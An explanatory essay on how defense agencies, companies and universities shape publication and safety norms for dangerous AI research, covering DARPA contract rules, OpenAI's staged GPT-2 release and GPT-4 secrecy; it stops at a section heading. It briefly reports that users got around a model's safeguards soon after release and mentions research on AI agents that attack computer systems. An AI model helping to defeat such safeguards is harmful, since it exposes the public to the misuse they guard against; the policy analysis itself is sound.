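# How the Funder's Mission Shapes Safety and Publication Norms in AI Research

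## Who pays for AI research and what counts as careful handling

Three kinds of funder pay for most research in artificial intelligence (AI): defense agencies, companies, and universities that rely largely on public grants. A defense agency wants a military capability, a company wants a product or a lead over its rivals, and a university wants knowledge that its researchers can publish. These differences matter most when a project produces something dangerous, such as a program that finds and exploits flaws in other people's software. The funder's purpose is then likely to affect decisions about who may see the result, who should test it, and whether outsiders may check the work.

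### What each funder buys

The most relevant defense funder here is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). It is a mission agency, meaning a government body that funds research to serve its own task rather than science in general. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so it pays universities, companies and other laboratories, which it calls performers, to do the work. A professor on an open campus may therefore be working toward a military goal, and the type of workplace doesn't reliably indicate who funds the research.

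Company money usually has a simpler purpose, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an awkward case because its legal form adds a second purpose while it still has to compete. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

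University researchers answer to grant-makers and to colleagues who judge them by what they publish. In the United States, the main grant-maker for computing research is the National Science Foundation (NSF).

In the 1960s DARPA, then called ARPA, paid for much of American AI research, mostly at a few universities such as MIT and Stanford. Companies now spend far more than the federal government. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), a yearly account of federal computing research, gives estimates that add up to about $4.2 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025. In the category for research mainly about AI, NSF had $549 million and DARPA $324 million. According to TechSpot, OpenAI alone spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion the year before. More than half of the 2025 spending went to Microsoft, one of its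 computing infrastructure suppliers, but the remainder is still twice the federal total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing power for training at $4.1 billion, about the same as the federal total.

These comparisons are rough because the council counts only the agencies that take part in its program, and fiscal years do not match calendar years. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain, and it may grow because the White House requested only $2.8 billion for 2026.

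Both the funding and the results of AI research have shifted to companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, looking for records broken, historical importance or many citations, so the count describes the most advanced systems better than research as a whole.

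### Open publication as the academic default

University researchers publish by default, and US policy supports them with a category called fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found the norm especially strong in AI. Researchers had protested against a new *Nature* journal on machine intelligence because it would charge for access, and leading conferences had begun to demand code and data along with papers. Openness spreads the benefits of a discovery and lets other people build on it and find mistakes.

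AI research has always been less open than its norms call for. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers or laboratories always release a working system, and that papers often lack the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication. The reasons are often practical or commercial.

A different reason to withhold research is that it is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, says that AI research should stay open and accessible to all, but also that it is prudent to restrict publication when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety.

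### When publication helps attackers and when it helps defenders

Publishing a risky result may give attackers something they lacked, but it may also show defenders what to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the conditions that determine which effect is larger. They take the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and apply it to individual pieces of knowledge.

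How much a publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers must also understand what they read and supply whatever skill, money and equipment the paper leaves out. Publication therefore most helps people of middling ability, who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. The form of the publication also affects who benefits. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had nearly reached it, while code helps weaker ones. Trained weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, help people who could not afford to train the model themselves.

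Researchers sometimes defend publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask what choice they would like the whole field to make. That seems right, because if everyone may use this argument, nobody has a reason to hold back.

Defenders also gain only from knowledge they lacked and can use. In addition, a solution has to exist, enough people have to work on it, and it has to reach everyone at risk at a bearable cost. Software flaws often meet these conditions. The maker can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw without help. Publishing it after the maker has had time to prepare a patch therefore tends to favor defenders.

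Publishing research on how to make a new virus can help attackers more than defenders, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (HIV is Shevlane and Dafoe's example). The case for publishing is stronger if doctors could have a treatment ready in reasonable time.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where the case for openness is unusually strong. Much AI misuse exploits social habits rather than code. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from recognizing each other by voice. Software that detects machine-made content is of limited help, because attackers can run their output through the detector and use only what it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm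 than good in a significant fraction of AI cases.

This was a reasoned guess. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, reports that no public benchmark yet measures the balance for such systems working on their own. The argument has moved further toward restriction in biology, where *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) holds that openness may not favor defense. It suggests letting trusted institutions use sensitive systems through a monitored connection after identity checks. The framework deliberately covers only intentional misuse. It leaves out what open science does for medicine, prosperity and public oversight, so a result that is bad for security may still be worth publishing.

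### Two reasons for keeping a result back

Researchers may withhold a result for safety, because others could do harm with it, or for advantage, because commercial or military rivals could gain from it. The two can look the same to outsiders, who see only a paper published without its code or a model released without a description of how its developer built it.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size and training data secret, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told Kahn (2023) in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. Without the interview, outsiders would have had no good way to tell which reason mattered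 more.

Sometimes the same set of restrictions seems to reflect both public safety and commercial motives. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that these safeguards restrict functions in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a large model to train a smaller one). Limits on help with cyberattacks or pathogens protect the public. The limit on distillation protects Anthropic's lead, but it may also protect the public, because a rival's copy could lack the original's safeguards. The motive for that limit is therefore unclear.

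For a defense agency, protecting an advantage and preventing harm are nearly the same task. If an adversary could use a result, the agency has lost an advantage and the country faces a new danger, and classifying the result addresses both problems.

Not releasing code is weak evidence of caution. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. In 27 of them, the researchers did not release their code or prompts, but the review credited only four of those 27 with a concrete protective measure. Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories would use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They wanted such decisions to follow established procedures that people outside the laboratory also saw as legitimate.

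### Five tests of careful handling

Motives are hard to establish, so it is safer to compare funders by what they and their researchers did. Five questions cover most of this comparison.

1. Did anyone notice the risk before the result spread? Nobody can recall a paper or a set of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a low bar, however. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, 31 of the 54 papers acknowledged that the work was dual-use, and only seven of those 31 included a concrete countermeasure, such as reporting a flaw, limiting access or giving defenders specific advice.

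2. Did anyone attack the system in testing? A red team is a group with permission to attack a system as an adversary would, in order to find its weaknesses. Its failure to break in is limited comfort. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that Anthropic had good reason to release Mythos and Fable cautiously, but adds that users apparently got around the safeguards shortly after the public release.

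3. Did the funder withhold no more than the danger required? *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, so that a developer can show the evidence for a safety claim without handing over the dangerous capability. Trade secrets and hazardous information go through the same four levels. The scheme could therefore reduce how much a company hides without revealing why it hides the rest. A funder that publishes everything passes this test with no effort, so a pass means little on its own.

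4. Did the people who could defend themselves hear in time? With a software flaw this usually means warning the maker before the public. AI often offers no such obvious person to call. The potential victims of a cloned voice include anyone who takes payment instructions by telephone.

5. Could someone independent of the funder check? An outside evaluator, meaning an organization other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims, needs enough access and time to do the job. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that restricted access makes evaluators miss more problems. Access is often poor: according to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them.

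A policy may do well on one measure of careful handling and badly on another. Strict secrecy can keep a weapon design from spreading, but it can also prevent outsiders from judging whether the design is safe, so a single score for each funder would probably be misleading.

### Funders choose different topics

Funders are hard to compare mainly because they pay for different research. If defense projects withhold more of their work than university projects do, the cause may be the defense agency's habits or the topics it funds. For example, the topic could explain the whole difference if the agency pays for work on breaking into computers while the university studies machine translation.

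Federal spending figures suggest the size of this problem. In fiscal year 2025, DARPA put about 54% of its computing research money into electronics and 19% into cybersecurity and privacy, and it reported no spending in six of the twelve categories that the National Science and Technology Council uses. NSF reported spending in all twelve, with 5% in electronics and 6% in cybersecurity and privacy. Some of the separation is deliberate. The council says federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments", meaning agencies are supposed to choose topics that companies would neglect.

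AI research differs in the capability of the systems it produces as well as in subject. Universities working alone built only one of the 95 notable models of 2025, so they seldom hold the systems whose release would worry people most. Their openness may have done little harm mainly because they had less that was dangerous to release.

One way to correct for differences in topic is to compare funders that supported work on the same capability at about the same time. Such pairs are hard to find, and secret projects leave few public records, so the missing cases are probably among the riskiest. Correcting fully for topic would also ignore the funder's responsibility for choosing it. An agency that commissions a new method of attack and then guards it well has been careful in one sense, but it has also created the danger. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk at the start of a project,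 when the funder can still decide not to pay for it.

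## How defense contracts decide what may be published

University researchers published most of the early AI work that the military paid for. DARPA still funds a lot of open work. Whether a team may publish depends mainly on the terms it settles with the agency before the research begins.

### Open research on military money

AI research received little funding before the 1960s. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and the Air Force and Navy supported a few small groups. ARPA began funding the field on a larger scale when it opened its computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, in 1962. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the office built up large AI centers at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon, and later at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

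J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first director, argued that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it would improve command and control, the systems commanders use to follow events and give orders. He interpreted that purpose so broadly that, for the first ten to fifteen years, researchers felt essentially free of the need to produce immediate applications. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA also helped pay for DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the likely structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements, and its makers published in chemistry journals.

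In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress tied defense research more closely to military needs. The Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, denied defense research money to any project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* that the Pentagon had given reviewers no guidance on what those words meant and that their judgments varied widely. Army headquarters reversed half of its field offices' 28 rejections of projects already being funded. In general physics, the Navy's early reviewers rejected five of 200 projects and its final reviewers rejected 47.

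The military services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects, including 14 years of Navy research on preventing tooth decay. ARPA interpreted the law more broadly and disqualified none, although the auditors doubted several of its behavioral science projects. In October 1970 Congress relaxed the requirement in *Public Law 91-441* (1970). A project now needed only to have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a "potential relationship" to a military function.

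The National Research Council nevertheless credits the amendment with a lasting effect, because ARPA's managers now had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military. This is consistent with the audit if the law mainly affected which projects managers proposed afterwards. Lawrence Roberts, who became director of the computing office in 1969, also contributed by giving AI its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny from the Pentagon and Congress. Funding for the main universities barely fell, but ARPA wanted interim reports and more tangible results.

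Students and some faculty objected to military work on campus whether or not anyone could publish it. In April 1969 protesters occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did classified research, and the university gave up SRI the following year. After protests, MIT separated from its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems and became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973. MIT kept its other big military laboratory, Lincoln Laboratory, which took part in the speech-understanding program that ARPA began in 1971. The separations distanced the universities from some weapons work, but ARPA kept funding AI research at both.

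DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, tied AI more firmly to particular machines. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* is named for the program's three central applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. Methods still circulated freely in some parts of the program. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards held yearly speech recognition tests on common material, and outsiders such as AT&T and Cambridge University took part. The National Research Council found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, which may have narrowed the range of approaches.

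Research can therefore have a military purpose without being secret. But the move toward applications did affect publication indirectly, because the rules the government wrote in the 1980s protect basic research more fully than applied research.

### How classification became the only control

In the early 1980s officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology from open universities, and the National Security Agency was in a dispute with academic cryptographers about what they could publish. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the problem by the National Academy of Sciences, which published it in 1982. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel, which found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication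 had contributed little.

The panel also described a narrow gray area of unclassified research with near-term military value. It would have let the government see manuscripts in this area and ask for changes, but the university would have made the final decision.

President Reagan's directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, requires an agency to classify the results of federally funded fundamental research if it wants to control them for national security reasons. The agency may not restrict unclassified results unless a statute provides for it. It must consider classification before it awards the money and review its awards periodically afterwards.

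The directive contrasts fundamental research with proprietary research and industrial development. Its definition of fundamental research is slightly circular, because it protects the openness of the kinds of work that are usually open. It contains no test of how much harm a result could do.

The exception for statutes soon worried people who wanted open science. Export-control law, for example, can treat sharing technical information with a foreign citizen as an export, even inside an American laboratory, so an agency could restrict a project without classifying it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum.

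In the Department of Defense memo *Fundamental Research* (2010), Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told program managers not to design or run unclassified fundamental research awards in a way that brought them under export controls. He also told them not to manage the work in a way that made it subject to limits on publication or on foreign researchers. Exceptions were to be extremely rare and needed approval from senior managers.

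Much of this repeated a memo from 2008. In *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, Aftergood (2010) welcomed the policy as a possible check on habitual secrecy, but wrote that it was unclear why the department needed to restate it. One plausible reason is that contracting officers were still adding restrictions out of habit. The department did not amend its standard contract clause to carry out the Under Secretary's guidance on fundamental research until August 2013 (Department of Defense, 2013).

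### Budget category, workplace and contract terms

Carter's memo defines fundamental research in defense contracts by where the money comes from and where the work takes place. The Pentagon divides its research budget into numbered categories. Category 1 is basic research, category 2 is applied research, and the higher categories cover developing a technology into a working system.

| Budget category | University campus | Company or other site |
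|---|---|---|
| 1, basic research | Fundamental | Fundamental |
| 2, applied research | Fundamental, with rare exceptions | Not fundamental by default |
| 3 and higher | Open only if the agency chooses | Open only if the agency chooses |

An applied study of drone navigation could therefore be fundamental research in a campus laboratory but not in a company's office. The exception for applied research on campus has two conditions. The work must be highly likely to reveal how well a military system performs, or a manufacturing technology that is unique and critical to defense. The parties must also have recorded their agreement on restrictions in the contract or grant. Without that agreement, an agency cannot use the exception to restrict a finished paper.

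The contract's terms must then match the research category. DARPA promises to state in each solicitation and award whether the work is fundamental research, and to keep fundamental research awards free of publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), restrict disclosure by default. The DFARS clause *Disclosure of information* (2016) bars contractors from giving outsiders any unclassified information about the contract or a related program unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that is already public, and another covers information that the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, has approved for release in writing. A third covers fundamental research, but only if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project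 qualifies. A professor doing basic research under such a contract therefore cannot claim this exception based on the project's budget category alone.

The arrangement lets researchers know what they may publish before they hire students or collect data. Its weakness is that everyone must judge the work before there are any results. Carter told program managers and performers to watch for changes in the character of a project, but a restriction imposed midway would undo much of the certainty the rule is supposed to provide.

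### What DARPA reviews before publication

When an award is not for fundamental research, DARPA adds a clause that forbids the funded organization from sharing project information with anyone except its subcontractors without written approval from DARPA's Public Release Center. Authors submit their material at least three weeks before they want to release it, with a plain description of about 30 words and the name of their program manager. The requirement covers conference slides, videos, speeches and website text as well as papers.

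The center reviews the material for security and policy. Technical reports also receive a distribution statement, which determines who may have them. "Distribution Statement A" allows unlimited public release. DARPA's instructions to authors list no grounds for refusal and no way to appeal, so authors have little basis for predicting the decision in a difficult case.

Papers from unclassified fundamental research are exempt from this prepublication review, but press releases about it are not, because DARPA doesn't count publicity as a research result. The instructions are somewhat confusing because, after stating the exemption, they also require performers to submit a request for "all material intended for open publication", under a heading that covers fundamental research too. The specific exemption should prevail, since it is based on a department-wide instruction, though a cautious university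 office might still submit everything.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that people may not share freely. Defense contracts use the related term "covered defense information", which includes technical data with military uses. Under the DFARS clause, fundamental research by definition cannot involve any of it. A project that uses even one restricted data set can therefore lose its fundamental research exemption, even if the team never intended to publish the data.

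Contractors must also follow a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, on the systems that hold CUI. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) suspended the next phase of a program for certifying that contractors comply. The standard still applies, but for now the department will ask contractors only to assess their own compliance.

Classification is much stricter. Officials may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and then only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. Classification remains the proper way to stop publication of unclassified fundamental research on national security grounds.

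### Screening people instead of results

Researchers on fundamental awards may publish freely, but the department now examines their foreign ties before it pays them. Under a DARPA process that dates from 2023, when a program manager picks a proposal for funding, a security team reviews its senior and key personnel, separately from the scientific review. Watkins (2024) explains in *DARPA Fundamental Research Risk-Based Security Reviews Policy and Process* that the team compares what researchers disclosed with their public CVs. It also searches databases for co-authors, funding and patents that suggest a foreign government's involvement.

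DARPA's process has five levels, from no action to a ban on the award. At the levels in between, the university and DARPA agree on a mitigation plan, and riskier cases need approval from more senior officials. Only DARPA's director or deputy director may accept a risk without mitigation. A university can appeal a rejection to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

The criteria come from a matrix that the Department of War (2026) updated in March. It covers foreign talent recruitment programs, foreign funding, patents, and ties to organizations on any of 13 government lists. The department cannot fund a project if a key researcher currently takes part in a "malign" recruitment program, such as one that pays scientists to hand over unpublished American research, or if the project involves collaboration with a listed organization. Many other ties from the past five years require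 a mitigation plan. A co-author's connections can also lead to a plan, but they are not grounds for rejection on their own.

DARPA has rarely found a serious problem. According to Watkins, 219 of 223 cases from January to August 2024 needed no mitigation, and DARPA prohibited none. From October 2022 through December 2023, 331 of 370 needed no mitigation. The improvement may not reflect a change among researchers, because DARPA replaced its risk criteria during the earlier period. The counts also exclude scientists who decided not to apply.

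The rules have since become stricter. In *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* (January 2026), the Department of War announced a shared database of reviews, more spot checks and work on automated vetting. It is less clear whether these measures justify any harm they do to science. At a National Academies workshop, published as *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), a speaker called for an evaluation of how well such policies preserve useful international collaborations.

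These reviews can stop a researcher from passing on ideas early or working under a hidden obligation to a foreign government. They do nothing to keep a dangerous result from spreading, because a professor who passes can publish an entire method for anyone to read, including a foreign military. Failing the review doesn't prevent publication either, since the professor can publish the same method with another funder's money.

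Screening can still restrict how people work. In one of Watkins's cases, a researcher had several active ties to organizations connected with the Chinese government. The mitigation plan required the university to review his collaborations every quarter and required him to ask permission before starting new foreign collaborations. DARPA does not collect nationality or citizenship for these reviews, but researchers who studied or worked in China are more likely to have such ties, so the burden probably falls more heavily on them.

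### Two papers from one university team

Suppose a university's computer vision group receives two offers. DARPA offers a prime award (a direct agreement with the agency) for basic research on why image-recognition software fails when a picture changes slightly. A missile company offers a subcontract, funded from budget category 3, on a DARPA project to help a missile recognize vehicles.

DARPA's solicitation states that work under the prime award is fundamental research. The security team finds that the professor has a recent co-author at a listed Chinese university, so the group's university agrees to send DARPA regular updates on the professor's collaborations. The award does not restrict publication. A year later, the group discovers a printed pattern that makes most recognition software misidentify a vehicle. The students write a paper, post the code and present both at a conference.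 Nobody at DARPA has to read the paper first, but the university must ask the Public Release Center, and allow three weeks, before issuing a press release about it.

The group should negotiate the subcontract before signing it. Under Carter's memo, restrictions on a prime contract must not pass down to a subcontractor whose part is fundamental research. The company and the group have to define that part as fundamental, and the contracting office has to certify it. The company and the group might agree that the group will develop a general training method on public photographs, while the company tests it on the missile. The group could then publish as freely as it does under the prime award.

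But the company may want the students to work with the missile's sensor recordings, which the government has marked as CUI. The exemption then no longer applies, and the draft paper has to go to the Public Release Center. The draft describes a new training method and includes a table of the distances at which the sensor recognized different vehicles. The center would very likely refuse the table because it reveals how well a weapon performs. It might approve a version that describes only the method and tests it on public photographs. If the method itself revealed how the missile finds its targets, the center could refuse the whole paper.

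A refusal to allow publication would be hardest on a doctoral student who needed the paper for a dissertation, so some universities turn down contracts that permit such a refusal. If DARPA had classified the project, the results could not have been published openly.

Even if the training method were identical in both projects, the prime award would let the students post it the day they finished it, while the subcontract would require them to get permission.

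### Military sensitivity and public danger

In this example, DARPA protects the missile's recognition distances but allows a method for deceiving vehicle-recognition software to be published without review. The rule is meant to work this way, because it restricts results that are militarily sensitive, not those that endanger the public. The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) tells research managers to protect the department's "technological advantage" from adversaries who want to copy, weaken or disrupt its technology. That is a different problem from stopping a criminal who wants to clone voices or confuse a self-driving car.

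The two concerns overlap. An agency could classify software for shutting down power grids, since its release could damage national security. Software for fraud or harassment would rarely meet that standard, however many people it hurt.

The rule is well timed for noticing risks early, because agencies must consider classification before they award money, which is when Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted funders to assess misuse. But agencies look for harm to national security, which is the wrong thing to look for, at least from the public's point of view. After the award, no official has to read a fundamental research paper before it appears.

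The publication rules also don't require anyone to test a system by attacking it. DARPA pays for such testing through separate programs, such as GARD and SABER, and an ordinary award doesn't require it. The rules don't provide for warning people at risk either, and in a restricted project they could delay a warning. If the missile team found a flaw in commercial software, it would need approval to tell the software's maker, who would be an outsider under the contract.

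DARPA comes closest to withholding only what is necessary when it funds fundamental research, because it must either justify classifying a paper or leave it unrestricted. Restricted contracts do much worse because they withhold harmless information along with sensitive information until an official approves its release. Without counts of refused or altered papers, outsiders cannot tell how much harmless work stays hidden.

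Outside researchers can check published claims, but the agency that funds restricted research decides who sees it, and therefore who can check it. The Pentagon also handles appeals against security rejections.

Defenders of the present rule reasonably reply that a bright line protects open science. If program managers could hold back any paper that seemed dangerous, they would probably do it too often, because an official may get into trouble over a paper that helps an enemy, but hardly anyone notices a useful paper that never appeared. Researchers would also have to start projects without knowing whether they could publish. The present rule does not force anyone to publish, so the vision group could have warned carmakers first or withheld its code.

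The reply is weaker for AI than for the research Corson's panel had in mind. The panel's evidence was about how technology reached the Soviet Union around 1980. Foreign scientists who read an American physics paper usually still had to build something difficult. Someone who downloads working code or a trained model may have little left to do, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out. The budget categories also depend on a gap between basic research and its use, but in AI that gap can be only a few weeks.

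This is a better case for asking authors to assess possible misuse before they release code than for giving DARPA a veto over university papers. The case for a veto is still not strong, because DARPA has no special competence in judging dangers to the public and would be tempted to use the power for military secrecy. Requiring an assessment would arguably be compatible with the 1985 directive if the authors kept the final decision.

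## How companies decide what to publish and release

A company can keep a paper secret without a clause in a government contract, because it owns its employees' work and they normally need its permission to publish. Yet for most of the 2010s, the large technology companies let their AI researchers publish almost as freely as professors.

### Why companies published freely, and why many stopped

The companies wanted to hire academics, who wanted to keep publishing. When Facebook recruited Yann LeCun from New York University in 2013 to run its new AI laboratory, he insisted on open research. Apple kept its research secret, which made hiring harder, until December 2016, when its director of AI research told a conference that his staff could now publish.

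Papers improved a company's reputation at little cost. Google earned its money from advertising, so it gave up few sales in 2017 when its researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models. OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to encourage their researchers to publish. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but did not give competition as a reason for publishing less.

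Companies had more to lose by publishing once they sold the models themselves. OpenAI began charging for access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. After that, a paper on how to train a better language model also described a company's product. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had told his staff to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products.

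Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, lists other ways companies limit what outsiders learn: restricting access to data, announcing results in press releases or patent filings, and asking university partners to sign non-disclosure agreements. The essay gives no cases, so it doesn't establish how common these practices are, but one would expect them from a business that sells products.

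### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made its first well-known decision to hold back a model before it had a language model to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word of web text and could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, but it released only the smallest of four versions. This was a staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller or more restricted versions of a model first and watches for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the following nine months.

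| Parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) | Released | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | A paper and a blog post |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| 774 million | August 2019 | The first version of OpenAI's report |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | A better detector and an updated report |

OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions of its language model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with automated abuse. Larger versions generally wrote better, so OpenAI could use its experience with a smaller one to decide whether to release the next.

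Commercial secrecy probably does not explain the February decision, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit and did not set up its for-profit arm until March. However, it may have wanted publicity, and it would soon need a great deal of money.

During the delay, OpenAI shared the larger versions with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The standard agreement required them to show OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. This power is narrower than DARPA's over a restricted contract, but OpenAI decided what counted as a safety ground.

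Students soon showed that the secrecy would not hold others back for long. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version of the model and announced that he would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He had come to think that undercutting one cautious laboratory would make caution harder when a more dangerous model appeared. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their version in August, partly to show that it could be done. According to Wired, they used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI conceded that it could no longer rely on obscurity, because it had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it.

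OpenAI's staff monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2, including some forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans. Most of them understood little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have drawn some of this interest.

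The partners' experiments were less reassuring. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested GPT-2's fake news stories on readers for Cornell. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study without hand-picking again found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355- and 774-million ones. If that pattern holds, OpenAI took most of its risk when it released the 774-million version in August, and it gained little by waiting three more months to release the largest. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing, and it produced text that matched each ideology fairly well.

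It is hard to judge whether the delay worked, because nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. OpenAI found little misuse, but for six months the public had only the weaker versions. Solaiman and colleagues also admitted that they could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

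Many researchers objected at the time. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment that might prove wrong. In a later report, it asked the field to develop better ways of weighing the harms and benefits of publication, which it had found difficult.

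Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI raised a more specific objection. They had built GROVER, a similar model for generating fake news, and found that it could also recognize its own output with 92% accuracy. They argued that withholding a generator therefore withholds the best defense against it. OpenAI answered that a release also enables misuse, and that no detector is perfect. It also built a detector from a different kind of model. This detector recognized text from the largest GPT-2 about 95% of the time and did better than detectors built from GPT-2 models of the same capacity. OpenAI's argument was probably stronger, because defenders mainly needed samples of the model's output to train a detector, and OpenAI had published those in May.

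OpenAI chose its own testers for staged release, and a tester who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Leaks can also undermine staged release. Stability AI began offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

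### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 but eventually went ahead with it. It later sold access to GPT-4 without publishing its method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, data, hardware, computing power and training method, and gave competition and safety as the reasons in a single sentence.

OpenAI was much more open about how the model behaved. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent by presenting test scores, safety information and plain statements of the model's limitations together. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 invented facts and did not learn from experience after its release.

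Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4 were unhappy with the report. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticized it for lacking almost all the necessary detail, and could only speculate about the model's internal design. The missing detail also affects safety research. For instance, outsiders who don't know the training data cannot easily tell whether a model scored well on a test because it is capable or because it had already seen the questions.

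The safety reason seems weak for most of what OpenAI omitted. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has doesn't help a scammer, who couldn't afford to train such a model. The information was mainly useful to other AI companies. To justify secrecy on safety grounds, OpenAI would have to argue that the information would lead these companies to build dangerous systems sooner or less carefully. That argument is reasonable, but self-interest would justify the same secrecy. OpenAI planned to give more detail to outside parties who could advise it on balancing secrecy against scientific value, but it set no date. Sutskever admitted that competition was the main reason, which is better evidence of motive than anything in OpenAI's report.

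### Papers with unwelcome findings

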